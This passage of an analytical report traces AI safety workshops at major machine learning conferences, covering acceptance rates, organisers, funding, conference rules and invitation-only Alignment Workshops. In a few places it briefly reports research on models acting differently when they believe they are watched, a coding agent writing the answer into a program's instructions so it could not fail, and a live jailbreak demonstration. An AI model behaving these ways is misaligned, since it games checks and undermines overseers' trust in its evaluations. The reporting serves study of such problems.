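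It is fairly safe to assume that the narrow count rose from 2019 to 2022 to 2024 to 2026, but the table is a poor basis for estimating by how much. For the two periods to have equal counts, the missing lists for the earlier years would have to contain at least 11 more titles with these words. That seems unlikely, because the complete lists for 2021 and 2022 have one each.

### How fast the programmes grew

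Workshops in general became much harder to place on a programme. The next table shows how many proposals the conferences received and accepted.

| Programme | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 131 | 60 | 46% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 | 102 | 21% |
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% |
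| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 151 | 40 | 26% |
| ICML 2025 | About 150 | Not found | Not known |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |

The NeurIPS and ICLR figures for 2026 include invalid proposals. Without them, NeurIPS had 454 proposals and ICLR had 135, which raises their acceptance rates to 22% and 30%. The only indication for 2020 is in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* (Goldenberg, Nakashole and colleagues, 2021), which describes the 131 proposals for 2021 as roughly on par with the year before. Figures for NeurIPS 2019 and 2025 and for ICML before 2025 were not found.

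From 2022 to 2026, proposals to NeurIPS grew by a factor of 4.5 and accepted workshops by a factor of 1.6. The number of accepted workshops mostly followed the space and equipment available. Goldenberg and colleagues attributed the limit in 2021, when the workshops were online, to the demands of live-streaming. NeurIPS had a separate online day in 2022, but Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues dropped it the next year, as they announced in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (2023). For 2026 NeurIPS has rooms in three cities, with 48 workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta.

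The number of ICLR workshops doubled from 20 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 for a similar reason. *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, by Sui, Alquier and colleagues, attributes the increase to doubled capacity, with workshops on two days, while proposals rose by only 18%. The number of workshops on a subject could therefore have doubled without the subject becoming any more popular.

In 2026, NeurIPS barred anyone from being an organiser on more than two proposals, and it reports only five exceptions to its new limits on organisers. Repeat applications by a few people therefore don't fully explain the large number of proposals it received that year.

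### How the chairs' choices affect the counts

If a subject makes up a share p of the proposals, and chairs accept its proposals at a rate r_s and all proposals at a rate r, its share of the programme is p × r_s / r. This equals p only if chairs accept the subject's proposals at the overall rate.

Neu and Paquette received at least 60 proposals for ICML 2026 with some variation of "agentic AI" in the title, about 24% of the total. Of the accepted titles they list, three (7%) contain "agentic", and eight (18%) contain either "agentic" or "agents". If only "agentic" counts, the chairs accepted at most 5% of these proposals, compared with about 22% of the rest. If both words count, they accepted at most 13%, compared with about 19% of the rest. Either way, someone judging from the accepted list alone would underestimate researchers' interest in agents, possibly by a factor of more than three.

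Neu and Paquette rejected most of the agent proposals partly to leave space for other topics, but probably not only for that reason. They didn't compare proposals by topic until the second round, which removed only about 26 of the roughly 70 that remained. At least 52 agent proposals failed, so they must have rejected about half of those or more in the first round. Many people were rushing to propose the same subject, so a larger share of the proposals may have been unready.

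Grouping by topic matters most for popular subjects. If 20 teams propose nearly the same workshop, the chairs may accept one or two, and they may well accept the same number if 40 teams propose it. The count of accepted workshops would then stay flat while interest doubled. A proposal on an unusual subject has few direct rivals. Neu and Paquette describe a long tail of such subjects, from philosophy and governance to wireless networking and finance, and the final programme includes workshops on several of them. Technical AI governance may have benefited from having few rivals, so its place on the programme is weak evidence that many researchers work on it.

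It is unclear whether balancing raised or lowered the number of safety workshops, because none of the conferences reports how many safety proposals it received. The NeurIPS chairs named federated learning among their most crowded fields in 2021, reinforcement learning in 2022, and large language models in 2023 and 2024. They never mentioned safety, which suggests that it was not among the most oversubscribed subjects in those years. The rise in 2024 could therefore reflect more proposals, a greater willingness among the chairs to accept them, or both.

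By 2026, the large number of proposals about agents and the chairs' preference for narrower subjects may have made safety workshops less likely to be accepted, so their lower share at NeurIPS that year is not good evidence that researchers had lost interest in safety.

Workshops also differ in size. Safe Machine Learning accepted 35 papers in 2019 and Safe Generative AI had 171 posters in 2024, but each adds one to the narrow count. Sui and colleagues report that organisers at ICLR 2025 expected 3,685 submissions across 40 workshops, or about 92 each. So the number of safety papers could have grown much faster than the number of workshops, especially in years when the conferences had no rooms for more workshops.

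## Who organised the workshops

In a sample of 20 safety workshops from 2019 to 2026, most of the later organisers were new. If a small group ran most of the workshops, the growth in workshop numbers would be weak evidence that interest in safety had spread.

### Counting places and people

A person fills one organiser place for each workshop they are listed as organising, so someone who organises two workshops fills two places but counts as one distinct organiser. Dividing places by distinct organisers gives the average number of workshops per organiser.

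NeurIPS lists 12 organisers for the first SoLaR workshop, in 2023, and 12 for the second, in 2024. Six people organised both, so 18 people filled the 24 places, an average of 1.33 places each. ICML lists nine organisers for Next Generation of AI Safety in 2024, none of whom organised SoLaR. Including them brings the totals to 27 people and 33 places. The average falls to 1.22 only because each of the nine filled one place.

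The number of places equals the number of people times the average number of places per person. If places double from 40 to 80 and the average stays at 1.25, the number of people has doubled from 32 to 64. If the average has instead risen to 2.5, there are still 32 people, who fill twice as many places on average.

The same organiser's name can appear in different forms. NeurIPS lists one SoLaR organiser as "Xin Chen" in 2023 and "Xin Chen, Cynthia" in 2024. Sharon Li appears as "Yixuan Li" in the NeurIPS list of workshops for 2022, which also prints one person's name twice for a workshop on reinforcement learning. Counting every spelling as a separate person would overstate the number of organisers. The ICML programme book for 2019 gives only surnames, so different people could be mistaken for one. Its "Li" for the workshop on security and privacy is almost certainly Bo Li, who contributed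 to that workshop, and the count below assumes so.

### Twenty workshops

| Year | Workshops in the sample | Places | People | New to the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Safe Machine Learning; Uncertainty and Robustness; Security and Privacy | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 2020 | Towards Trustworthy ML; Uncertainty and Robustness | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2021 | Security and Safety | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 2022 | ML Safety; TSRML; New Frontiers in Adversarial ML; Trustworthy Embodied AI; Robustness in Sequence Modeling | 31 | 31 | 24 |
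| 2023 | SoLaR | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2024 | SoLaR; Next Generation of AI Safety; Safe Generative AI; Mechanistic Interpretability | 36 | 35 | 28 |
| 2026 | Agents in the Wild (first and second editions); Dynamic Alignment; Child Safety in AI | 31 | 27 | 23 |
| All | 20 workshops | 150 | 119 | 119 |

The sample covers about a quarter of the workshops in the wide count and none from 2025. It leans towards the better-known workshops, so it isn't random.

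The workshops had 150 organiser places, which 119 people filled, an average of 1.26 places each. Ninety-four of them organised only one workshop in the sample. The other 25 filled the remaining 56 places, five of which were Dawn Song's.

From 2019 to 2022, 56 people filled 71 organiser places, an average of 1.27 each. From 2023 to 2026, 67 people filled 79 places, an average of 1.18. Only four of those 67 had organised one of the earlier workshops in the sample: Song, Shibani Santurkar, Xinyun Chen and Vinith Suriyakumar. Most of the repetition in the later period came from two series, SoLaR and Agents in the Wild, where some organisers of the first edition returned for the second.

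The real fall was probably larger, because the sample leaves out the two Socially Responsible Machine Learning workshops of 2021 and 2022, which shared many organisers with TSRML and with the security and safety workshop. Including them would add 22 organiser places but at most eight people, raising the earlier average to at least 1.45. In those years a fairly small group ran several workshops under different names. The later workshops mostly had new teams, so their growth suggests that more people wanted to organise safety workshops.

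Teams also grew from an average of 6.5 people in the earlier period to 8.8 in the later one. The ML safety workshop in 2022 had five organisers for more than a hundred papers, while SoLaR had 12 for 60 papers a year later. The number of distinct organisers may, however, overstate how many people put serious effort into these workshops. In its call for 2026, ICML discourages proposals in which one or two people do most of the organising and the others, or an advisory panel, have only a peripheral role.

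### Companies, universities and nonprofits

Four of the eight organisers of Safe Machine Learning in 2019 worked at DeepMind and four at universities. A larger share of the reviewers were academics. Of the 44 listed in ICLR (2019), 30 worked at universities or public research institutes, 13 at company laboratories (counting OpenAI as a company), and one at both. Reviewing also seems to have been a way into organising, as Nicholas Carlini, Eric Wong and Tatsunori Hashimoto all reviewed for this workshop and later organised others in the sample.

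The uncertainty workshop at ICML that year had three organisers from companies and two from universities. According to ICML (2019), Thomas Dietterich was a professor, Dan Hendrycks was a doctoral student, and Sharon Li was about to leave Facebook to become an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The 2022 ML safety workshop had two organisers from companies, two from Berkeley and one from the nonprofit CAIS. Across the three teams, company researchers filled nine places, university researchers eight and nonprofit staff one.

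People can move between these categories. Hendrycks had gone from student to nonprofit director by 2022, and he and his two former advisers were three of the five organisers of that year's ML safety workshop.

The conferences' pages for later workshops mostly list organisers without employers, so the mix of employers after 2022 is harder to count, but it seems to have varied more from one workshop to the next. At least four of the nine organisers of Next Generation of AI Safety worked at OpenAI: Alex Beutel, Ian Kivlichan, Aleksander Madry and Santurkar. That fits the workshop's coverage of safeguards for products already in use. SoLaR's first organisers included doctoral students such as Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and Laura Ruis, professors such as David Krueger, and researchers from Meta and Microsoft. Rebecca Portnoff, an organiser of this month's child safety workshop, has led data science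 at Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse.

There is no clear sign that companies took over from universities, or the reverse. Researchers from nonprofits also took part as early as the 2016 reliability workshop.

### People who link the kinds of workshop

A few people organised workshops of more than one kind. The table gives the clearest cases and includes some workshops outside the sample.

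| Organiser | Workshops |
|---|---|
| Dawn Song | Security and Privacy 2019; Security and Safety 2021; ML Safety 2022; Agents in the Wild 2026; Dynamic Alignment 2026 |
| Nicholas Carlini | Towards Trustworthy ML 2020; ML Safety 2022 |
| Shibani Santurkar | Towards Trustworthy ML 2020; Next Generation of AI Safety 2024 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Uncertainty and Robustness 2019 and 2020; ML Safety 2022 |
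| Silvia Chiappa | Safe Machine Learning 2019; Uncertainty and Robustness 2021 |
| David Krueger | Aligned Artificial Intelligence 2017; SoLaR 2023 and 2024 |
| Kayo Yin | SoLaR 2024; Mechanistic Interpretability 2024 |
| Maarten Sap | SoLaR 2024; Pluralistic Alignment 2024 |
| Vinith Suriyakumar | Robustness in Sequence Modeling 2022; Child Safety in AI 2026 |

The ten organisers of the ICML 2019 workshop on security and privacy link two groups that otherwise look separate. Nicolas Papernot and Florian Tramèr chaired Towards Trustworthy ML the next year, and Bo Li and Song helped start the series that ran from the security and safety workshop to TSRML.

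Bo Li was the most regular organiser of the trustworthy workshops, but was only a panellist at the 2022 ML safety workshop. Victoria Krakovna organised two general safety workshops, Safe Machine Learning and the ML safety workshop. Krueger organised two different kinds of workshop, first the 2017 alignment workshop and later SoLaR, where alignment researchers met people who worked on bias.

Shared organisers show that two communities had contact, but not that their members read each other's papers. The links between the ML safety workshop and the workshops on trustworthy machine learning and security also depend on only three shared organisers: Song, Carlini and Steinhardt, who was on the ICML 2019 team.

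### Who paid

Most organisers thanked their sponsors without publishing the amounts. The table lists the sponsors of six workshops.

| Workshop | Sponsor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and Robustness, ICML 2019 | Google and DeepMind | Not found | Travel awards |
| Debugging Machine Learning Models, ICLR 2019 | OpenAI and Google | Not found | Not found |
| Towards Trustworthy ML, ICLR 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Not found | Not found |
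| Security and Safety, ICLR 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000 | Two prizes and free registrations |
| ML Safety, NeurIPS 2022 | CAIS | $110,000 | $100,000 for prizes, and most of the rest for staff time |
| Trustworthy AI for Good, ICML 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation | Not found | A prize and travel support |

CAIS accounts for 97% of the two known amounts combined, so the ML safety workshop is a poor guide to what a workshop normally costs. The 2021 grant was small but could still help many people because the conference was online. After the prizes, it left about $60 for each of the 25 free registrations, while a travel award for an in-person meeting has to cover a flight and a hotel.

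Some funders also supported the organisers' own research. Hendrycks, for example, lists fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. A funder can therefore support the same person first as a student and later through a workshop.

In return, sponsors got public thanks and, in some cases, work on a subject they cared about. Companies could also meet students they might hire. ICML lets workshop organisers order a table for a sponsor, paid for by either the organisers or the sponsor. There is no published evidence that any sponsor chose the papers.

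However, sponsors and organisers overlapped. Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards at a workshop that their own researchers helped to organise, and CAIS paid for one that its director helped to organise. There seems to be no published objection to these arrangements. One could reasonably object that a prize such as the one for discussing existential risk gives its funder influence over what people study, but the organisers announced the terms openly and made that prize optional. The case for disclosure is stronger than the case against sponsorship, because readers can judge a funder's influence only if the organisers name the funder and the amount.

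### The limits on organisers

All three conferences now restrict how many people can organise a workshop, and two of them restrict how many workshops one person can propose.

| Conference | Organisers per workshop | Proposals per person | Earlier editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | At most 8 | At most 2 | Neutral, but the team should include newcomers |
| ICML 2026 | At most 8, with 5 or 6 recommended | No fixed limit, but organisers must declare other ICML proposals | Favours a first or second edition |
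| NeurIPS 2026 | At most 8, with 5 or 6 recommended | At most 2 | Neutral, but the team should include newcomers |

These limits are recent. Dieng, Oala and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025*, only discouraged people from submitting several proposals and left the decision to the chairs. Sui and colleagues then tried to avoid accepting many workshops with the same organisers and speakers, and wanted strong representation from the Asia-Pacific region, where the conference took place. A year later Araujo and colleagues set fixed limits, including a maximum of two proposals per speaker. ICLR (2026) still checked for repeated organisers when choosing among the best proposals, so even an organiser within the limits could count against a proposal.

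The NeurIPS chairs introduced both of their limits in 2026 to protect the quality of workshops. If someone appears on too many proposals, the chairs either remove that person from all of them, provided the co-organisers agree, or reject the offending proposals without review. This can penalise co-organisers who followed the rules.

The limit of two workshops per organiser would have affected at least one person in the sample. At NeurIPS 2022, Anima Anandkumar was listed as an organiser of TSRML and of two workshops on machine learning in the sciences, one of which had 12 organisers. Workshops outside safety therefore also had large teams and people who organised more than one workshop.

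Because the limit applies to proposals, it considerably reduces a person's chances of having one accepted. NeurIPS accepted about 22% of valid proposals for 2026. If each proposal had that chance independently, someone on two proposals would have a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 72% for someone on five. These figures are rough because proposals differ in quality, but they show why a researcher might have joined many teams before the limit.

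The limits apply to each conference separately. Song organised Agents in the Wild at ICLR in 2026 and is now organising Dynamic Alignment at NeurIPS, which the rules of both conferences allow. NeurIPS does ask applicants whether anyone on the team has submitted a related proposal elsewhere.

The size of a workshop's team also depends on who counts as an organiser. ICML lists a team of 16 for Trustworthy AI for Good, twice its limit of eight. It allows additional volunteers to help run a workshop, which may explain the difference. For 2027, ICLR counts advisers and student volunteers towards its limit of eight. It also asks each team to nominate at least one experienced researcher from outside the team to help review proposals.

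### What the limits mean for a series

A series that wants to return to NeurIPS has to keep enough experienced organisers to reassure the chairs while making room for new ones. Zamzmi and colleagues complain that proposals from series sometimes rely too much on the popularity of earlier editions. Even if each series kept seven organisers and added only one newcomer, SoLaR would have to drop at least five of its 12 organisers from 2024, and ResponsibleFM at least seven of its 14 from 2025.

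Agents in the Wild has adapted well to these rules. Its first two editions each had eight organisers, and the second kept three from the first and added five. If every later edition did the same, 53 people would fill the 80 organiser places across ten editions, compared with eight people if the team never changed. This rotation spreads the work widely, but it depends on the few who stay to remember how the previous edition worked.

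A large team also reduces the number of papers a workshop can receive. NeurIPS bans submissions from organisers and their research groups, so eight professors from eight universities would exclude eight research groups, possibly the ones most active in the subject. This is a practical reason to choose the recommended five or six organisers. The four 2026 workshops in the sample nevertheless had seven or eight each.

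At ICML, a series' age can also count against it. Neu and Paquette sometimes, but not always, preferred a new group to a returning one. Six of the titles they list are numbered as second editions and two as third editions, with none higher. NeurIPS, which is officially neutral about a series' age, accepted a sixth workshop on mathematical reasoning and an eighth on robot learning for this month. Not every workshop puts its edition in the title, but the difference is consistent with the two conferences' stated policies.

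Moving between conferences can also help a workshop. Mechanistic Interpretability returned to ICML in 2026 after a year at NeurIPS. This was its third edition but only its second at ICML, so it had an established audience and its organisers could still present it as fairly new there.

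## Socials and invitation-only workshops held beside the conferences

Some organisers of official safety workshops also ran events that a conference's workshop chairs did not review. Socials were on the official programme and open to everyone at the conference. Other events took place nearby, usually just before the conference, and their organisers decided who could attend. None of these events had a call for papers, so there are no accepted papers to show who came or what they worked on.

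### The ML Safety Social

Organisers of a social at NeurIPS in 2022 had to come from at least two institutions and submit a one-page plan. NeurIPS (2022) described socials as "socially focused, rather than technical like Workshops", and suggested debates and round tables instead of research talks. A small committee considered whether the event would be open to all, interest about 75 to 150 people and get them talking. It did not assess the research behind the proposal. NeurIPS (2025) made the same distinction between socials and workshops.

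David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer ran the ML Safety Social in New Orleans. They planned a "semi-structured" meetup where people could find authors whose papers they had read and use the Swapcard app to arrange one-to-one meetings. Suggested topics included trust in advanced AI, concrete threat models, governance and interpretability.

Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022* (2022) gives the time as 1 to 3 a.m. on Wednesday 30 November, probably in Universal Time, which would be 7 to 9 p.m. on Tuesday in New Orleans. The same list shows Deborah Raji and others leading an open discussion of ethics review in the next room at the same time. Anyone interested in both safety and ethics had to choose between them, a year before SoLaR, an attempt to bring the two communities together.

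There seems to be no headcount for the social and no published account of its conversations. CAIS, which counted the social among its own programmes, estimated that it cost about $15 per participant. On a budget of $5,200, that implies roughly 350 people, including anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. If the estimate is roughly right, the social drew at least twice as many people as NeurIPS expected at such events. CAIS later rated it nearly ten times as cost-effective as that year's ML safety workshop.

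### A private event the day before

Lummis also organised a smaller event near the convention centre on Monday 28 November, with Mauricio Luduena and in partnership with CAIS. It was an unconference, where participants supply most of the content. According to *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022), it was free and private, with an application form and room for up to 100 people.

The schedule included four and a half hours of facilitated discussions and one-to-one meetings, and an hour and a half of short talks over lunch. Earlier editions took place in 2018 and 2019. Adam Gleave, who later founded FAR.AI, particularly liked their small discussion groups.

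### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI runs the longest series of invitation-only safety meetings alongside the three conferences. It calls them workshops, but they are not on any conference's official programme. The dates below come from its *Past Events* list.

| Date | Place | Conference | Participants | Programme committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | None | 80 | Not found |
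| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | 149 | Not found |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | ICML | 129 | Adam Gleave, Brad Knox, Mary Phuong, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Robert Trager |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz | None named | 160 | Anca Dragan, Adam Gleave, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dawn Song, Robert Trager |
| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR | Over 150 | Not found |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | Over 300 | Not found |
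| 2–3 March 2026 | London | None named | Over 200 | Adam Gleave, Daniel Kang, Victoria Krakovna, Nicolas Moës |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | Nearly 200 | Kimin Lee, Xudong Pan |

FAR.AI counts the San Francisco meeting as the first in the series but may not have organised it. In *Alignment Workshop talks*, Ngo (2023) credits researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University with organising it. They invited 80 leading machine learning researchers for two days. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI opened with a talk on the possibility of AGI, and Paul Christiano spoke on how misaligned systems could take over.

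Hendrycks described the talk as "largely an invitation for people to take up further work". It listed problems that researchers could study on existing models, such as attacks on language models and Trojan detection. Hendrycks also warned that someone could relabel accuracy as "truthfulness" and present an ordinary improvement as safety research. Hendrycks therefore advised authors to report a measure of general capability alongside their measure of safety, because if both rise, the model may simply have become smarter.

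FAR.AI hosted the second meeting, in New Orleans. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) lists participants from the large AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government agencies. The programme had 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks of a few minutes each. In a live demonstration during his presentation, Zico Kolter got GPT-3.5 to explain how to hotwire a car.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for this meeting, or about $1,100 for each of the 149 participants, though more than 500 people came to the evening social and the grant may not have covered all the costs. CAIS estimated about $200 per participant for the 2022 ML safety workshop, most of it prize money. A private meeting depends much more on a funder than an official workshop, whose organisers get a room from the conference.

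Some committee members have also organised official workshops. Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and Song had done so before they joined the committee for the Santa Cruz meeting, which 160 people attended (*Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024)). Krakovna, who also helped organise Safe Machine Learning and the ML safety workshop, helped plan the London meeting. The San Diego meeting, held three months before London, drew over 300 researchers, the most so far. In mid-November 2026, FAR.AI's *Alignment Workshop* page listed no meeting after Seoul, so there may be none alongside NeurIPS in December.

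### From speculation to measurement

Talks at four of the meetings covered why safety evaluations of models may be unreliable. In San Francisco, Ajeya Cotra spoke about why safety is hard to measure when a model has situational awareness, which means it has information about its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. In New Orleans, Owain Evans described a kind of reasoning that might let future models cheat on evaluations, though GPT-4 was still poor at it.

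By December 2025, researchers could measure in existing systems a fault that had been a long-term concern in early 2023. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that awareness of being evaluated had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025)). In Seoul, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan varied the stated chance that someone was watching. The higher the chance, the more the models' compliance differed from when they believed they were unobserved (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)).

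The other subjects also broadened. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) covers robustness, governance and AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it worked against its developers. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) covers auditable safety standards and the institutions needed to oversee AI. In Seoul, speakers from Alibaba, Fudan University and Tsinghua University joined those from American and European organisations.

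### Vienna, July 2024

The Vienna meeting took place on a Sunday, five days before ICML's official workshop on the Next Generation of AI Safety. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports 129 participants, 11 invited speakers and 12 lightning talks. About 250 researchers came to an open social afterwards. Nearly 100 returned on Monday for an unconference with 18 more lightning talks and five discussion sessions.

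The five committee members came from FAR.AI, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Safety Institute, the University of Texas at Austin and an AI governance group at Oxford. Phuong, the member from DeepMind, also gave a talk on testing models for dangerous capabilities. NeurIPS and ICLR do not allow organisers to speak at workshops they organise.

Gleave opened the day with a panel of Krakovna, Krueger, Trager and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. They agreed that technical work alone would not be enough. Hadfield argued that safety depends on the way many agents interact within political and social systems, as well as on whether each agent is aligned.

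Speakers in the main talks disagreed about existing models. Stuart Russell compared adding safety to them afterwards to taming an alien technology, and called for systems designed with formal guarantees from the start, as in aviation and nuclear power. Neel Nanda, who was more hopeful about existing models, described decoding the algorithm that one model had learned and argued that researchers can reverse-engineer neural networks much as they would a complicated program. Both may be right, since decoding one algorithm falls far short of guaranteeing how a whole system will behave.

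Nicholas Carlini spoke about a decade of research on adversarial examples, in which thousands of papers had produced little progress on defences. "Please learn from our mistakes," he told the alignment researchers, urging them to choose problems carefully and work out how to evaluate solutions. The advice was useful for a field that was recruiting from adversarial machine learning.

David Bau had rewritten his talk on the way to Vienna, after the worldwide computer failure involving the security company CrowdStrike stranded him in Zurich, in a hotel that could not check in guests or control its lights. He used the hotel as an example to argue that people need to understand a system well enough to take over when it fails. Helen Toner considered much of the debate on AI governance speculative and wanted better evidence and clearer concepts. In the keynote, Jan Leike of Anthropic discussed how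 to supervise a model on tasks where nobody knows the right answer.

### The case for invitation

FAR.AI chooses the audience for its workshops as well as the speakers, whereas anyone who has registered can attend an official workshop. It can invite both a company's head of safety and a professor who doubts the whole subject, and neither has to submit anything. The San Francisco programme had such a mix, including Christiano's talk on takeover and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "More intelligent agents behave less coherently", which challenges the idea that a very capable system would single-mindedly pursue one goal. Ngo said the content ranged "from very concrete to highly speculative", with many interruptions and debates.

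Private meetings can also protect people who speak frankly. The London and Seoul meetings, including every conversation at the venue, were "off-the-record by default" (*London Alignment Workshop* (2026); *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*). Journalists could attend, but they could report a conversation only if the participant explicitly agreed. Plenary speakers could choose to go on the record. Under these rules, an employee of an AI company could discuss a problem that the company had not announced, but outsiders cannot check whether many did so because the conversations were private.

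Some candid remarks from these events still became public. In Seoul, Hadfield-Menell described asking a coding agent to improve the instructions for a simple planning program. The agent wrote the answer into the instructions, so the program could not fail. Hadfield-Menell admitted being slow, like the rest of the field, to take this kind of cheating seriously.

*My First AI Safety Workshop* (Kyungeunlim, 2026), the fullest account by a participant, describes three or four scheduled one-to-one meetings on each day in London, plus many unplanned ones. Kyungeunlim had recently moved into AI safety from physics and industry. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who then criticised Kyungeunlim's project as if reviewing a paper. Someone else suggested a possible collaboration. Kyungeunlim thought the selectivity helped people trust each other from the start, because "everyone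 had already passed a certain bar".

FAR.AI also publishes praise from Dragan, who calls the series "my go-to event in alignment", and Knox, who found it the most productive academic event per unit of time. Both served on programme committees, and FAR.AI selected the quotations, so their praise is weak evidence of what a typical participant thought.

### The case for an open call

Invitations go to people the organizers already know about or whose applications they like. Anyone can fill in FAR.AI's expression of interest, but the form for London asked applicants about their experience, their goals and the people they hoped to meet. Kyungeunlim came through a fellowship that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, and only about 15% of the fellows who applied for London were accepted. An unknown student with a good result has a better chance under an open call with double-blind review.

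Conference workshops are also open to new organisers. The *NeurIPS 2022 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) invited proposals from any interested researchers. Someone who thinks the existing safety workshops neglect a subject can apply to start another, whereas FAR.AI and its committee choose the subjects at an Alignment Workshop.

An official workshop leaves a fuller public record than a private meeting. *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) lists 18 recorded sessions, which are valuable for people who could not attend. For the official workshop that Friday, ICML had authors upload the final versions of their papers to OpenReview, a website that conferences use to review and post papers. Readers can check a paper's methods, cite it and see who wrote it. A student can also show acceptance at a conference workshop to a supervisor who has never heard of FAR.AI.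 A private meeting offers much less of this, especially to people who attend without speaking.

Open calls and invitations also reach different people. Organisers can use an open call to find researchers they have never heard of, but a busy professor with no interest in safety is unlikely to answer one. A personal invitation might persuade that professor to spend two days on the subject. FAR.AI has combined the two approaches to some extent, since its evening events in New Orleans and Vienna drew far more people than the meetings did.

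FAR.AI does not seem to have published a survey of Alignment Workshop participants. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* reports "positive feedback" and credits the meeting with bringing alignment into the mainstream, but gives no figures for either. The closest available survey is of an online unconference that was not attached to a conference. According to Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* (2024), 400 people registered, about 60 to 100 took part in sessions and 19 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Most participants therefore did not reply, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic.

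## Did open calls draw academics into safety research?

The claim that open calls drew academics into safety research rests on four premises:

1. Calls that name familiar subjects, such as adversarial examples or privacy, attract people from outside safety research.
2. Easy terms of submission make it cheap for them to try.
3. Prizes and required explanations make authors think about the larger risks.
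4. People who take part later do more safety research than they would have done otherwise.

The last premise matters most. A workshop could attract a hundred outsiders who each wrote a thoughtful page about human extinction, but it would have no effect on research if they all went back to their old subjects.

### Familiar subjects

The mix of papers fits the first premise. The 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop accepted far more papers on adversarial examples than on long-term safety, as Krakovna reported, and many of the authors probably did not think of themselves as safety researchers. Workshop titles seem to matter too, since the workshops on socially responsible machine learning accepted far more fairness papers than the security workshop that some of the same people had run.

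Authors may relabel work they were already doing as safety research. A list of accepted papers doesn't show which authors had taken up a new question. Finding out would require reading what each author published before and after the workshop.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which paid for the 2022 ML safety workshop, said in its 2023 evaluation that it did not expect people preparing papers for the workshop to choose significantly more relevant subjects than they would have chosen anyway. Any benefit had to come later. CAIS had an incentive to judge the event favorably, so this admission is fairly strong evidence that the call mostly collected existing work.

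Computer scientists in general were also writing more about ethical values and social problems. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, trained a classifier to find sentences on these subjects in about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49% of those sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024, although their share of all papers hardly changed. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 26% to 4%.

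An academic who first submitted to a safety workshop in 2023 could easily have been part of this wider movement. The measure is much broader than safety, since it also covers health care and misinformation. Markus and colleagues suggest that norms among computer scientists changed, research became more applied and computational social science grew. Workshops may have helped change the norms, but the study does not measure their contribution.

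Some people at a safety workshop also cared about safety already. According to ICLR, the 2019 organisers hoped to make the conference's community more aware that the impact of its work matters, and to provide a forum for "concerned researchers". A doctoral student who already worried about safety, and had no colleagues who did, could have gained a lot from the day even though the workshop hadn't drawn them into the field.

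### Easy terms

Because workshop papers are short and non-archival, an academic who is curious about safety can try the subject without giving up a conference publication.

The same terms attract papers that researchers would submit to any venue. Machine learning researchers are used to sending a paper from one venue to the next. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that a search for the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 found 680, of which 427 had been published at another venue. AAAI published 72 of them, and its deadline was six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions, which left enough time to revise a paper but not to research a new one. A workshop that allows dual submission and has a deadline near a main conference's will attract finished papers in much the same way.

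Easy terms also do little to reduce the work of entering a new field, because most of that work is the research. Suppose a conference submission takes 30 hours of polishing and answering reviewers, and a workshop submission takes ten. A student who needs 400 hours to do a first safety project would spend 410 hours in total instead of 430 by choosing the workshop, a saving of about 5%. A student with a finished paper would save the same 20 hours, but that is two-thirds of the work they have left.

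This premise is more convincing for formats that accept small pieces of research. Someone can write a two-page idea paper, or one of ICLR's tiny papers, in days. A philosopher could even send SoLaR a paper already published outside machine learning. No one seems to have tested the premise by comparing how many first-time safety authors strict and permissive calls attracted.

### Prizes and required explanations

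The 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop offered $50,000 for explanations of how papers related to existential risk, but the winning entries are not readily available. The best evidence on whether such exercises make people think comes from NeurIPS itself, which in 2020 required every submission to include a broader impact statement describing its possible good and bad consequences for society.

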